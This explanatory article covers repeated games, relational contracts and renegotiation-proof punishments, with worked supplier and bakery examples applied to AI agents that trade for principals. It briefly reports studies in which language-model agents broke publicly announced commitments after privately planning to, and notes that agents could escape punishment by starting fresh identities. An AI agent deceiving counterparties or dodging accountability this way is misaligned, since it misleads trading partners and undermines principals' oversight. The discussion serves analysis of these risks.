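# Reputation and renegotiation-proofness when AI agents make repeated deals

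## When one side would gain by breaking a repeated deal

In a repeated deal, the same parties trade again and again on terms they settled at the start, as with a standing order or a monthly service contract. Economists use the theory of repeated games to study when each side will keep its word simply because doing so is in its interest. The question now also arises for AI agents, which are systems based on language models that decide and act for a person or firm, called the principal. Agents have begun to buy, sell and make contracts for their principals. The two ideas from the theory that matter most here are reputation, which is what others believe or can look up about a party's past conduct, and renegotiation-proofness. An agreement is renegotiation-proof, roughly, if the parties would not agree to waive its penalties when the time came to apply them.

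Suppose a flour mill and a chain of bakeries each have an agent to handle their contracts. The agents agree that the mill will deliver ten tonnes of flour every Monday for a year, at $500 a tonne. Making and delivering a tonne costs the mill $440. In the third month, a bad harvest raises that cost to $540, and from then on the mill loses $400 every Monday.

The mill's agent can perform at a loss, renege, or ask to renegotiate. Reneging means breaking an agreed term without the other side's consent, for example by skipping a Monday shipment or sending a cheaper grade under the old label. Renegotiating means replacing the old terms with new ones that both sides accept. Some contracts provide for renegotiation in advance. The law journal article *Renegotiating International Business Transactions* gives the example of a twenty-year electricity supply contract with a clause that reopens the price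 if fuel costs change dramatically.

New terms can benefit both sides, but a higher price alone usually doesn't if the mill would have kept delivering anyway, because the bakery pays more for the same flour. But suppose the mill would otherwise stop, and replacement flour at short notice would cost the bakery $600 a tonne. Then any price between $540 and $600 leaves both better off than a breakdown. Changing terms other than price can do better still. If delivering twenty tonnes every second Monday saves the mill $50 a tonne in haulage and costs the bakery $10 a tonne in storage, the agents can switch to that schedule and cut the price to $480. The bakery comes out $10 a tonne ahead, and the mill's loss falls from $40 a tonne to $10. Economists call a change that helps at least one party and leaves nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. The law firm Benesch similarly advises companies facing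 price shocks to look at delivery schedules, quantities and scope before demanding a plain price increase.

Now suppose the harvest was fine. The bakery has spent $50,000 on a silo that fits only this mill's trucks, and it cannot recover that money by leaving. The mill's agent reports that costs have risen and asks for $560 a tonne. The extra $60 on 520 tonnes a year comes to $31,200, which is less than a new silo, so the bakery pays. This is opportunistic renegotiation, and a bakery that expects it will not build the silo. The hold-up problem is this underinvestment, caused by the fear that a partner will force a worse price once the cost is sunk.

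The bakery's agent receives the same message about rising costs whether the mill's request is honest or opportunistic, and it usually cannot inspect the mill's books. If it refuses every request, it will sometimes lose a supplier it wanted to keep, but granting them all will encourage many more.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

Simplifying the case to a standard game, the prisoner's dilemma, helps show what could keep either side honest. Each week the mill can cooperate by shipping the agreed flour, or defect by shipping a cheaper grade. The bakery can cooperate by paying in full, or defect by withholding money over an invented complaint. The mill's payoff comes first in each cell.

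| | Bakery cooperates | Bakery defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Mill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Mill defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 2 they would get if they both cooperated.

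When a deal repeats, a party that cheats today can lose tomorrow's business. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. δ can reflect interest, in which case δ = 1/(1+r), where r is the interest rate per period. Interest matters little in weekly trade, since even 10% a year gives a weekly δ of about 0.998. δ can also stand for the chance that the dealings continue, which usually matters more in a case like the mill's. If there is a one-in-five chance each week that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason, δ is about 0.8.

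The simplest strategy that uses this is the grim trigger: cooperate until someone cheats, then never cooperate again. Suppose both sides follow it. A party that keeps cooperating gets 2 every week, which is worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1−δ).

A party that cheats gets 3 this week and 1 in every week after, which is worth

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1−δ).

Cooperation holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) gives

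2 ≥ 3(1−δ) + δ,

and since the right-hand side equals 3 − 2δ, the condition is δ ≥ 1/2. With δ at 0.8, honesty is worth 10 and cheating 7. With δ at 0.4, honesty is worth about 3.3 and cheating about 3.7, and the deal fails. Put in terms of the mill, an even chance of another week's business is just enough.

The minimum δ depends on the payoffs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* shows that δ must be at least the one-time gain from cheating divided by the gap between the cheating payoff and the punishment payoff. In the game above, that is (3−2)/(3−1), or 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma used in the MIT notes, the payoffs are 5 for cooperating, 6 for cheating and 1 for mutual defection. δ need only reach 1/5 there because the gain from cheating is small relative to the loss from punishment.

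A cost shock works in the other direction. If the bad harvest means that cheating with the cheap grade pays the mill 5 this week instead of 3, the threshold rises to 3/4. If the high costs are permanent, so that honest delivery at the old price will never again pay the mill more than 1, it loses nothing when the relationship collapses. No value of δ below 1 then keeps the mill honest under the old terms, and the deal can survive only if the terms change.

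A party must also be willing to carry out its threat, which a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires. It is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone after any history, including histories that never occur. Those histories have to be included because a punishment that works as a deterrent is never carried out, so a looser standard would allow empty threats. Grim trigger meets the stricter standard because, once each side expects the other to defect forever, defecting yields 1 a week and cooperating yields 0.

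Whether grim trigger is subgame-perfect depends on how the rule is written. Northwestern University's course notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* show that a version in which each player reacts only to the *other's* defections fails. Suppose the mill has cheated once and the bakery has not. The bakery now defects forever, but under its own rule the mill still cooperates for one more round, because the bakery's record is clean. The mill would earn 0 in that round, when it could earn 1 by defecting. If a defection by either party instead switches both to permanent defection, the strategy is subgame-perfect whenever δ ≥ 1/2.

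Punishment can also be temporary. The same notes describe a rule under which both sides defect for a fixed number of rounds after a breach and then start afresh. The shorter the punishment, the more patient the sides must be for the deal to hold. Two rounds of punishment are enough if δ is at least about 0.618, and three rounds are enough if it is at least about 0.544.

All these calculations consider departures by one party alone, not whether both parties would rather drop the punishment. Ray (2006) pointed out in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that players who can keep talking after a breach may well prefer to ignore it and resume cooperating, in which case the threat of punishment does not deter anyone.

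### Why a known last round is a problem

The mill's contract runs for 52 weeks. Suppose both agents know that no business will follow it. In week 52 neither has future business to protect, so both defect, whatever happened before. In week 51 each knows that the other will defect next week whatever happens now, so cooperating gains nothing and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, back to the first. Solving a game from its end like this is called backward induction, and here it rules out cooperation regardless of the number of weeks or the size of the stakes.

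MIT OpenCourseWare states the general result that if a one-round game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium and the players repeat it a known, finite number of times, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game is to play that same outcome in every round. This need not hold if the one-round game has both a good equilibrium and a bad one, because the players can then agree to play the good one in the last round if everyone cooperated earlier and the bad one otherwise. They can't do this in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only a bad equilibrium.

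A deal with no fixed end, or with a real prospect of renewal, is much easier to sustain than the same deal with a known expiry date. Even then, repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both parties defecting every week from the start is also an equilibrium at any δ.

### What can hold the deal, and what changes with AI agents

The mill has three reasons to keep its promise. The first is future business with the same bakery. The second is its reputation with other bakeries, which may hear about the cheap flour and stay away, so the mill could lose their business too. The third is outside enforcement by a court, by a marketplace that can expel a trader, or by an escrow arrangement in which a third party or a program holds the money until the flour arrives. Real contracts rely on all three at once, and when one is weak, the others have to be stronger.

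The theory implicitly assumes that a player stays the same over time, remembers what happened and has something to lose. This is mostly true of firms but may not be true of AI agents.

The first problem is identity. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. In their example of a pair of twins, Anna gets blamed whenever Betty misbehaves, so if Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't improve Betty's behavior. A bakery that vows never to deal with the mill's agent again has a similar problem if the mill can retire that agent and start a new one under another name. For this reason, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats sanctioned operators' right to create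 "new" agents as a question for governance.

Memory is a second difference. A player using grim trigger must know whether anyone has ever cheated. An agent knows what its model learned in training and what its deployer gives it, including instructions and any stored records of past dealings. If the bakery's system does not carry the record of week 12 into week 13, its agent cannot punish in week 13, even if its instructions firmly tell it to. The deployer can also later delete or edit the record.

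No one can sue the agent either. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, report that no AI system has yet been given legal personhood and that the law currently traces every action back to a legal person. They cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. The United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national statutes. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Its rules cover changing and ending contracts as well as making them. Making the agent itself the debtor would bring back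 the identity problem. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises the question of which copy would bear the legal personhood when several instances of one model are running.

None of this matters much if the other side can identify the principal and the principal controls what its agent does, because the principal is then the real player. The mill will still be there next year, it has a name and a bank account, and it chooses which agent to run. The second condition is less likely to hold. Arbel and colleagues argue that principals cannot practicably watch every decision, and agents do break their word when nothing holds them to it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that language models departed from publicly announced moves in 56.6% of one-shot scenarios. *When Agents Lie* (2026) found that in repeated games, an agent that departed from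 its announcement had in most cases already stated the departure in its private plan.

The last difference is how hard it is to reopen a deal. Between people it can be very hard. The economics paper *Strategic Determination of Renegotiation Costs* mentions delay and legal costs, and adds that a firm can deliberately make reopening harder by hiring a manager who gets angry when anyone objects to the original agreement. Software agents don't need a meeting or a cooling-off period. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think it plausible that assistants will bargain for their users at ever higher frequency, much as trading algorithms already do in stock markets. This helps a mill with a bad harvest, because its agent can propose fortnightly loads within the hour. But an agent with no harvest problem can just as easily ask for a better price every Monday, and one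 caught cheating can open talks about forgiveness before the punishment has begun.

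## Theory: deals that hold because future business is worth more

A relational contract is an agreement that both sides keep because their relationship is worth more to them than anything they could gain by breaking the agreement. No court has to enforce it. For example, the bakery might promise the mill a bonus whenever the flour is unusually good, even though "unusually good" is too vague for a judge to rule on. Employers often make promises like this, and much of the theory is about employment. In *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, MacLeod and Malcomson (2023) look back on their 1989 contribution and the work that followed it.

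### The limit on what each side can promise

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, worked out how large such promises can be before the other side should stop believing them. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, restates the bound, which in words is

largest bonus − smallest bonus ≤ δ/(1−δ) × (s − s̄).

The bonuses are discretionary, so nobody can force the bakery to pay them. In the formula, s is the total the two sides expect to gain per period while they keep trading, and s̄ is the total they would get per period if they parted. The factor δ/(1−δ) is today's value of $1 received every period, starting with the next. It equals 4 when δ is 0.8 and 1 when δ is 0.5. So if trading together adds $1,000 a week and δ is 0.8, the largest and smallest bonuses can differ by at most $4,000.

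The bound comes from adding two limits, one on the largest bonus and one on the largest refund. After an excellent delivery, the bakery owes the largest bonus but could keep the money, so it pays only if its share of the future gains is worth at least that much. After a bad delivery, the bonus may be negative, so the mill owes a refund. It pays only if the mill's share of the future gains is worth at least as much as the refund. The gap between the highest and lowest bonus equals the largest bonus plus the largest refund, so it cannot exceed the two shares combined, which is the whole future gain.

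How the parties split the gain therefore does not affect whether the deal holds, as long as they can shift money between them through the regular price. Martimort, Semenov and Stole have a similar result for penalties in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*. In their model of a buyer and a seller with private costs, the split of breach penalties between the two sides does not affect whether a long-term contract is enforceable.

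The gap is the mill's reward for milling carefully. If careful milling costs an extra $5,000 a week, a gap of $4,000 won't persuade the mill to do it, however generous the bakery's agent promises to be.

### A supplier whose costs jump

A deal with a fixed price and no bonuses has the same problem. Suppose a supplier can deliver one unit each period, worth 20 to the buyer, who pays 10 on delivery. The unit costs the supplier 6 with probability 0.8 and 16 with probability 0.2. The cost is drawn afresh each period, and both sides see it before delivery. If the supplier refuses to deliver, the relationship ends and both get 0 from then on.

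The supplier's expected profit per period is

0.8 × (10 − 6) + 0.2 × (10 − 16) = 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.

When the cost is 6, delivering earns 4 and there is no temptation. When the cost is 16, delivering loses 6 today but keeps a future in which the supplier earns 2 a period on average. It delivers only if

6 ≤ 2δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives 6 − 6δ ≤ 2δ, so δ must be at least 0.75.

Now let δ be 0.7. The supplier's future profits are worth 2 × 0.7/0.3, or about 4.67, and it reneges the first time the cost reaches 16. This is wasteful, because even at that cost the unit is worth 4 more to the buyer than it costs to make. On average the trade creates 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4 = 12 a period, so from the next period on, the relationship is worth 28 to the two sides together. The supplier reneges anyway because it gets only 2 of the 12.

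A higher price in the expensive periods can fix this. Call the surcharge x. It cuts the supplier's loss from 6 to 6 − x, and because expensive periods come up a fifth of the time, it also raises expected profit from 2 to 2 + 0.2x. With δ at 0.7, δ/(1−δ) is 7/3, so the supplier stays if

6 − x ≤ (7/3)(2 + 0.2x).

Multiplying by 15 gives 90 − 15x ≤ 70 + 7x, so x ≥ 20/22, or about 0.91. The lowest price that keeps the supplier in the deal during high-cost periods is therefore about 10.91. At that price, the supplier still loses about 5.09 on each high-cost delivery, but its future profits are worth the same amount.

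The buyer should be glad to pay the surcharge, because it raises the deal's value to the buyer at the outset from about 18.2 to about 32.7. At a flat price of 10, the deal ends at the first cost shock, but with the surcharge it continues indefinitely. The supplier gets about 7.3 either way, because the surcharge is just enough to keep it from leaving.

### Terms that move only as far as they must

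Economists call models of this kind limited-commitment models, because each side can promise only what it will later want to deliver. The classic one is in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988), where a firm employs a worker who dislikes swings in pay, while the firm doesn't mind them. The market wage varies randomly, and either side can freely leave and trade at that wage instead. The worker would like a constant wage, but could earn more elsewhere in a boom, and the firm could hire someone for less in a slump.

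Thomas and Worrall showed that in the best wage deal neither side will break, each state of the market has its own range of wages. If last period's wage is inside the current range, it stays the same, and otherwise it moves to the nearest edge. Suppose the ranges are 9 to 12 in normal times, 11 to 14 in a boom and 7 to 10 in a slump, and the wage starts at 10. A boom raises it to 11. When normal times return, it stays at 11, because 11 is inside the normal range. Only a slump brings it down to 10.

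Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, consider a contract in which the wage will fall tomorrow even though the firm is in no danger of leaving. The firm could pay a little less today and a little more tomorrow. A worker who dislikes swings in pay would accept a slightly lower average wage for steadier pay, so the firm would profit and the worker would be no worse off. The original contract therefore wasn't the best available, and the wage should fall only when the firm would otherwise leave. By the same reasoning, it should rise only when the worker would otherwise leave.

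The supplier case is simpler than this, because its price drops back to 10 as soon as the cost does. Under Thomas and Worrall's rule, the higher price would persist until the buyer was about to leave. A lasting increase can be smaller. The supplier's average cost is 8, so at δ = 0.7 a permanent price p keeps it in if

16 − p ≤ (7/3)(p − 8),

which gives p ≥ 10.40. When the first shock hits, the supplier would accept either 10.40 from then on or 10.91 in expensive periods only. If nobody minds price swings, the two schemes are also worth the same to the buyer. A buyer that prefers steady prices will choose the permanent 10.40, and this preference is what makes terms persist in the theory.

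Some evidence suggests that real arrangements work this way. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, studied households in three Indian villages that helped each other through bad years with no legal means of enforcing repayment. They compared a version of the model in which terms go back to their starting point whenever possible, as in the supplier case, with one in which past transfers affect later ones. The second version predicted household consumption better than the first, and both did better than a model of complete insurance. Taking past transfers into account would help because a household has more reason to give up grain this year if doing so earns it a better claim on its neighbours next year. The model was less accurate about how consumption was spread across households, since the richer ones consumed less than it predicted.

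How much insurance such a deal can provide depends on patience. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, showed that sufficiently patient people should eventually share risk fully, while less patient people can at best share it partly. His earlier working paper, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1993), gives an example in which a coin toss each period decides which of two people receives an income of 1 and which receives nothing. Both value income by its square root, so half the income gives about 0.71 of the satisfaction of the whole. If δ is 0.5, sharing equally forever is worth about 1.41, but keeping everything today and never sharing again is worth 1.5, so whoever wins the toss keeps the money. Equal sharing becomes possible once δ reaches about 0.59.

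### What weakens such a deal

In the supplier case, the lowest δ at which the deal holds is the loss from delivering at high cost divided by the sum of that loss and the profit per period that a breach would forfeit. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the price at 10.

| Change | Loss when cost is high | Profit per period at stake | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
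| After a breach, supplier earns 1 a period elsewhere | 6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| High cost is 19 instead of 16 | 9 | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| High cost comes up 30% of the time | 6 | 1 | 0.86 |

The second row shows the effect of a better outside option, which is what a party gets if the relationship ends. In Levin's bound, this is a higher s̄. In Thomas and Worrall's 1988 model, outside options are poor because everyone is assumed to hear about a breach, so a worker who reneges can never again get a long-term contract and has to work for the market wage. If other firms don't hear about the breach, the worker can sign a similar contract with one of them and has much less to lose.

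Labor market studies give this model mixed support. The model implies that a worker's wage should depend on the unemployment rate when the worker was hired and on the best and worst rates since then, because each could have tempted one side to leave. Thomas and Worrall report that Macis (2006) found that all three mattered among Italian manufacturing workers. But studies of American and British data found that the worst rate had a weaker effect or none. The evidence more consistently supports a version in which the worker can leave and the firm can't.

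A larger shock makes the deal harder to keep, because it raises the loss today and lowers the profit that the supplier can expect later. Klein (1996), in an article that Bolton (2019) excerpts in *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts*, describes every such relationship as having a self-enforcing range, with trouble starting when market conditions move outside it. Shocks harm a deal when they make leaving more attractive, but more risk can also help. Kocherlakota's working paper shows that if incomes become riskier but the best possible income stays the same, sharing gets easier, because living without sharing becomes worse and the temptation to keep a good harvest doesn't grow.

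A known end date undermines cooperation less here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the contract runs for 52 weeks and δ is close to 1. In week 52 the supplier delivers if the cost is 6 and refuses if it is 16, so the expected value of that week to the supplier is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The last two weeks are worth 5.76, which is less than the 6 it would lose by delivering at high cost in week 50. The last three are worth about 7.81, which is more than 6. So the supplier will deliver at a loss through week 49, but not from week 50 on.

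The deal doesn't unravel further because the buyer pays on delivery, so even the final week is worth having when costs are low. If the buyer paid a month later, it would have no reason to pay for the last load. The supplier therefore wouldn't ship that load, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier week, back to week 1. Outside penalties can also stop the unravelling. In the village model of Ligon and colleagues, a household that breaks its word may suffer social stigma, which is enough to support some cooperation even when the last year is known in advance.

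Finally, a partner can't respond to what it can't observe. If the buyer can't see costs, a supplier that is paid 10.91 whenever it reports high costs will always report high costs. The buyer can instead pay 10.40 every week, which keeps the supplier in the deal without anyone checking its costs. With the surcharge, the average price would be only 10.18, so the buyer pays about 0.22 more a week because it can't see the supplier's costs.

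Hidden quality is a harder problem, because a flat price doesn't solve it. Suppose δ is 0.8, the supplier's future profits are worth 8, and a cheap substitute would save it 3 this week. If the buyer always notices, the supplier would lose 8 to save 3. If the buyer notices one time in three, the expected loss is only about 2.67, so cheating is profitable.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) applies the theory to AI agents themselves, treating a long-lived agent's persistence as its discount factor, δ. An agent earns u_H in each period it works diligently. If it slacks, it gets u_L for that period and then loses its bonuses for good. It works diligently if δ ≥ (u_L − u_H)/u_L, so if u_H is 4 and u_L is 5, δ need only be 0.2. But the proof assumes that the agent always loses all later payoffs after one lazy period, which requires near-perfect monitoring. It also assumes that the agent cares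 about the bonuses.

### Writing the surcharge in advance or agreeing it later

The buyer and supplier could arrive at 10.91 in two ways. They could start with a contingency clause that raises the price to 10.91 whenever a published cost index reaches 16. Or they could write only "10 per unit" and change the price when the shock comes.

Battigalli and Maggi (2008), in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, assume that every clause takes some effort to write and ask when a contingency clause is cheaper than amending the contract later. The clause costs more at first because it has to describe the circumstances as well as the action, but the parties write it only once. Amending later avoids that description but requires a new amendment each time circumstances change. In the supplier case, the chance that this period's cost differs from the last one is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. With δ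 at 0.9, the expected amendments cost as much as 0.32 × 9, or about 2.9, amendments made today, so the clause is the better choice if it costs less than that. With δ at 0.7, the clause would have to cost less than three-quarters of an amendment.

This matches Battigalli and Maggi's general finding that uncertain conditions and long relationships favour contingency clauses, while stable conditions favour later adjustment. In between, the parties may start with a plain term and later replace it with a contingency clause. Battigalli and Maggi suggest that this could explain why many supply contracts in the American natural gas industry gained more contingency clauses over time. They also find that moderately patient parties should leave the less burdensome tasks to informal promises and save formal contracts for the tasks a supplier would be most tempted to skip.

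AI agents can draft both clauses and amendments with little effort, so it isn't obvious which they will favor. But a clause helps only if one of them anticipates the contingency, while they can write an amendment after the shock has come.

At δ = 0.7, any high-cost price between 10.91 and about 32.73 would keep both sides in the relationship. The buyer would be willing to pay more than the unit is worth in a bad period because it expects to make so much in the good ones. Besides changing drafting costs, a clause sets the price within that range before either side is under pressure. Without one, the agents have to bargain over the price while the supplier is threatening to leave, and a buyer that expects to do badly in that bargaining faces the hold-up problem.

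A badly fitting clause can also leave a partner worse off than if the parties had left the matter open, because a court may enforce it to the letter. In Klein's best-known example, General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy all its closed metal car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at variable cost plus 17.6%. The exclusivity was meant to protect Fisher, which had to invest in equipment useful only for General Motors. Then demand for cars soared. According to Klein, Fisher used labor-intensive methods and put its plants far from the assembly lines, since it could add 17.6% to every extra dollar of wages and transport. General Motors eventually bought the company. Ronald Coase later disputed that Fisher had behaved this way, but the logic of the example doesn't depend on whether it did.

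Clauses and later adjustments also affect deterrence differently. A supplier that collects 10.91 under a clause has kept its word, and any supplier that refuses to deliver still risks losing the relationship. If the supplier refuses first and the buyer then offers better terms to win it back, the buyer has dropped the punishment, the weakness Ray pointed out. Walking away would cost the buyer about 10 a period. Battigalli and Maggi's punishment is easier on the injured side, because the party that broke the deal pays a fine and trade then returns to normal.

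## Theory: punishments that survive renegotiation

Suppose the mill and the bakery follow the grim trigger, and the mill ships the cheaper grade once. Under that strategy, both must now defect forever and earn 1 a week each, though they would earn 2 each if they went back to cooperating. The mill's agent apologizes and proposes that they do so. The bad shipment doesn't change what either side can earn from now on, so the bakery's agent does better by accepting.

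The mill's agent can work this out before it ships anything. If the bakery is going to forgive, cheating brings 3 this week and 2 in every later week, which beats 2 every week at any value of δ, so the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, add that the grim trigger is itself hard to believe. If two parties think cooperation can last, it is odd to expect them to give it up for good because one of them cheated once.

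The same problem undermines one of the few ways to sustain cooperation when the last round is known. Ray gives an example with two rounds and three levels of cooperation. The best level gives each party 4, but a party that cheats on it gets 5. The middle level gives each party 3 and the worst gives each 1, and neither party can gain by departing alone from either. The parties can plan to play the best level today, then the middle one tomorrow if both complied and the worst one if somebody cheated. A cheater gains 1 today and loses 2 tomorrow, so anyone with δ above 1/2 complies. But if the parties can talk again before the second round, they will pick the middle level whatever happened in the first, so a cheater loses nothing.

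### Two tests for an agreement

Farrell and Maskin respond by counting only agreements that the parties would not want to rewrite partway through. A continuation is the part of a plan that remains to be played after a given history. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly better for both parties than another. The grim trigger fails because its continuations include both "cooperate from now on" and "defect from now on", and both parties prefer the first. Bernheim and Ray independently proposed the same definition, also in 1989, and called it internal consistency.

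The parties will renegotiate only if both strictly prefer the new terms, since a party that would gain nothing has no reason to agree. A punishment can therefore survive as long as one party would lose by dropping it.

An agreement can pass the weak test without being good. For example, defecting every week regardless of history passes because that plan has only one continuation, so there is nothing to compare it with. Two parties following this plan might well notice a better one. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and none of its continuations is strictly worse for both parties than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin concede that this requirement may be too strict, because it can rule out an agreement based on an alternative that the parties wouldn't believe in either. Some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof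 equilibrium.

### Making the victim want the punishment

The prisoner's dilemma has a punishment that passes both tests. After the mill cheats, it cooperates for one week while the bakery defects, so the mill ships proper flour and the bakery holds back part of the payment. Then both go back to cooperating. If the mill cheats again during the punishment week, the week starts over. If the bakery cooperates when it should be punishing, the bakery is punished instead. If both depart from the plan in the same week, they carry on as if neither had.

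It is easiest to compare these paths by their average payoff per week, which is the discounted total multiplied by (1−δ). Steady cooperation averages 2. From the start of the punishment, the mill gets 0 for one week and 2 from then on, so its average is

(1−δ) × 0 + δ × 2 = 2δ.

The bakery gets 3 for one week and 2 from then on, so its average is

(1−δ) × 3 + δ × 2 = 3 − δ.

Since δ is below 1, 3 − δ is more than 2, so the bakery is better off punishing than forgiving. When the mill's agent proposes dropping the punishment, the bakery's agent will refuse.

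The last step is to check that nobody gains by departing from the plan unilaterally. With discounting, checking single departures is enough, because if a series of departures is profitable, some single departure is too. There are three to consider.

*Cheating during normal trade.* The mill gets 3 this week and then faces the punishment, so honesty pays if

2 ≥ 3(1−δ) + δ × 2δ.

This rearranges to (2δ − 1)(1 − δ) ≥ 0, which holds when δ ≥ 1/2.

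*Refusing the penance.* If the mill defects during its punishment week, it gets 1 instead of 0, but the punishment starts over. It goes through with the week if

2δ ≥ (1−δ) + δ × 2δ,

which rearranges to the same inequality, so again δ must be at least 1/2.

If the bakery cooperates during the punishment week instead of punishing, it gets 2 rather than 3 and then has to do penance itself. It is therefore worse off both that week and later, whatever δ is.

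The threshold is therefore 1/2, the same as for the grim trigger. The possible continuations are normal trade, worth (2, 2), and the two punishments, worth (2δ, 3−δ) and (3−δ, 2δ). The parties would never both gain by switching between normal trade and a punishment, so the plan is weakly renegotiation-proof. It is also strongly renegotiation-proof, because no combination of outcomes in this game would make both parties better off than they are under any one of the three continuations.

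With δ at 0.8, the punishment is worth 1.6 to the mill and 2.2 to the bakery. Cheating averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.88 for the mill, slightly less than the 2 it gets from honesty. Under the grim trigger, cheating would average only 1.4, so one week of penance deters it by a much smaller margin. The bakery must therefore catch at least 62.5% of bad shipments for a single week of penance to deter cheating, compared with 25% for the grim trigger.

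A longer penance closes most of this gap. The table keeps δ at 0.8.

| Punishment | Cheater's average once it starts | Victim's average once it starts | Lowest detection rate that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week of penance | 1.60 | 2.20 | 62.5% |
| 2 weeks of penance | 1.28 | 2.36 | 34.7% |
| 3 weeks of penance | 1.02 | 2.49 | 25.6% |
| Grim trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25.0% |

Three weeks of penance punish the cheating mill almost as harshly as permanent defection would, and the victim benefits from them. Four weeks would be too long, because the mill would rather defect and start over than complete the penance.

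To survive renegotiation, a threat has to reward the party that carries it out. Under the grim trigger, the bakery hurts itself by punishing the mill, so a sensible agent will try to avoid doing it. The penance rule fixes this because the bakery would have to give something up to forgive the mill.

### How far the result extends

In their reply *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with showing that renegotiation leaves the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma unchanged. This result depends on an outcome that is both very bad for the cheater and better for the victim than normal trade, in which the cheater cooperates and the victim defects. The result is unusual because many games have no such outcome.

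For two-player games in general, Farrell and Maskin look for one suitable punishment per player. Suppose the parties want average payoffs v₁ and v₂. To punish player 1, they need a pair of actions that gives player 1 less than v₁, even if player 1 cheats on the punishment in the best possible way, and gives player 2 at least v₂ while punishing. They need a second pair with the roles reversed. If both pairs exist and the parties are patient enough, the payoffs can arise in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. A slightly looser version of these conditions is also necessary. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the target payoff is 2 for each player, the cheater can get at most 1 during the punishment and the victim gets 3.

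In competition between firms, the second property is harder to satisfy. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that choose how much to produce and want to share the monopoly profit. Without renegotiation, patient firms can sustain any split in which both earn something. If they can renegotiate, each firm must get more than a ninth of the profit. To punish a firm with a smaller share, the other would have to flood the market, which would cut into its own much larger share. When the firms compete on price instead, each needs almost a third.

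If firms competing on price can't randomize their prices, no profitable agreement passes even the weak test, because the firm being punished can slightly undercut the punisher and take its profit. This result requires that prices can change by any amount, however small. Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*, show that if prices move in fixed steps, such as one cent, the weak test no longer rules out any relevant outcome.

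Farrell and Maskin also describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which renegotiation rules out cooperation. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and a tie gives both players 0. If they play at random, each wins a third of the time and they tie the rest. They would do better to take turns winning, which would give each an average of 1/2. But however one player tries to punish the other, the other has a reply that earns at least as much as the punisher gets. So the punisher can't gain at the cheater's expense, and only random play survives renegotiation, no matter how patient the players are.

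This example is fragile. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that in almost all two-player games with finitely many actions, sufficiently patient players have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that wastes nothing. Slightly changing the payoffs of the rock-paper-scissors game is enough to restore such an equilibrium. The theorem guarantees efficiency only in normal play, so the punishments that support it may still be wasteful. It also doesn't establish whether a particular pair of traders has a high enough δ.

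Farrell and Maskin's proof of their sufficient conditions has a gap. Sometimes no single pair of actions gives the payoffs the parties want, so they have to alternate between several. Every stretch of the alternation must then pass the weak test too. Farrell and Maskin build the alternation partly out of random choices that each player makes independently. In a working paper, *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, Günther (2017) gives a game with two actions per player in which independent choices can't produce the payoffs this step needs. Günther keeps the original conditions and repairs the proof with a different alternation and punishment. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) published a note under the same title, which is the version to consult for payoffs of this kind. The problem doesn't affect mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which needs no alternation.

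A fixed end date can also have odd effects. Ray describes a lender and a borrower who know how many loans there will be. The lender chooses whether the borrower puts the money into a good project or a bad one, and earns the same interest either way. The lender can therefore threaten to insist on the bad project after a default, and would gain nothing by relenting.

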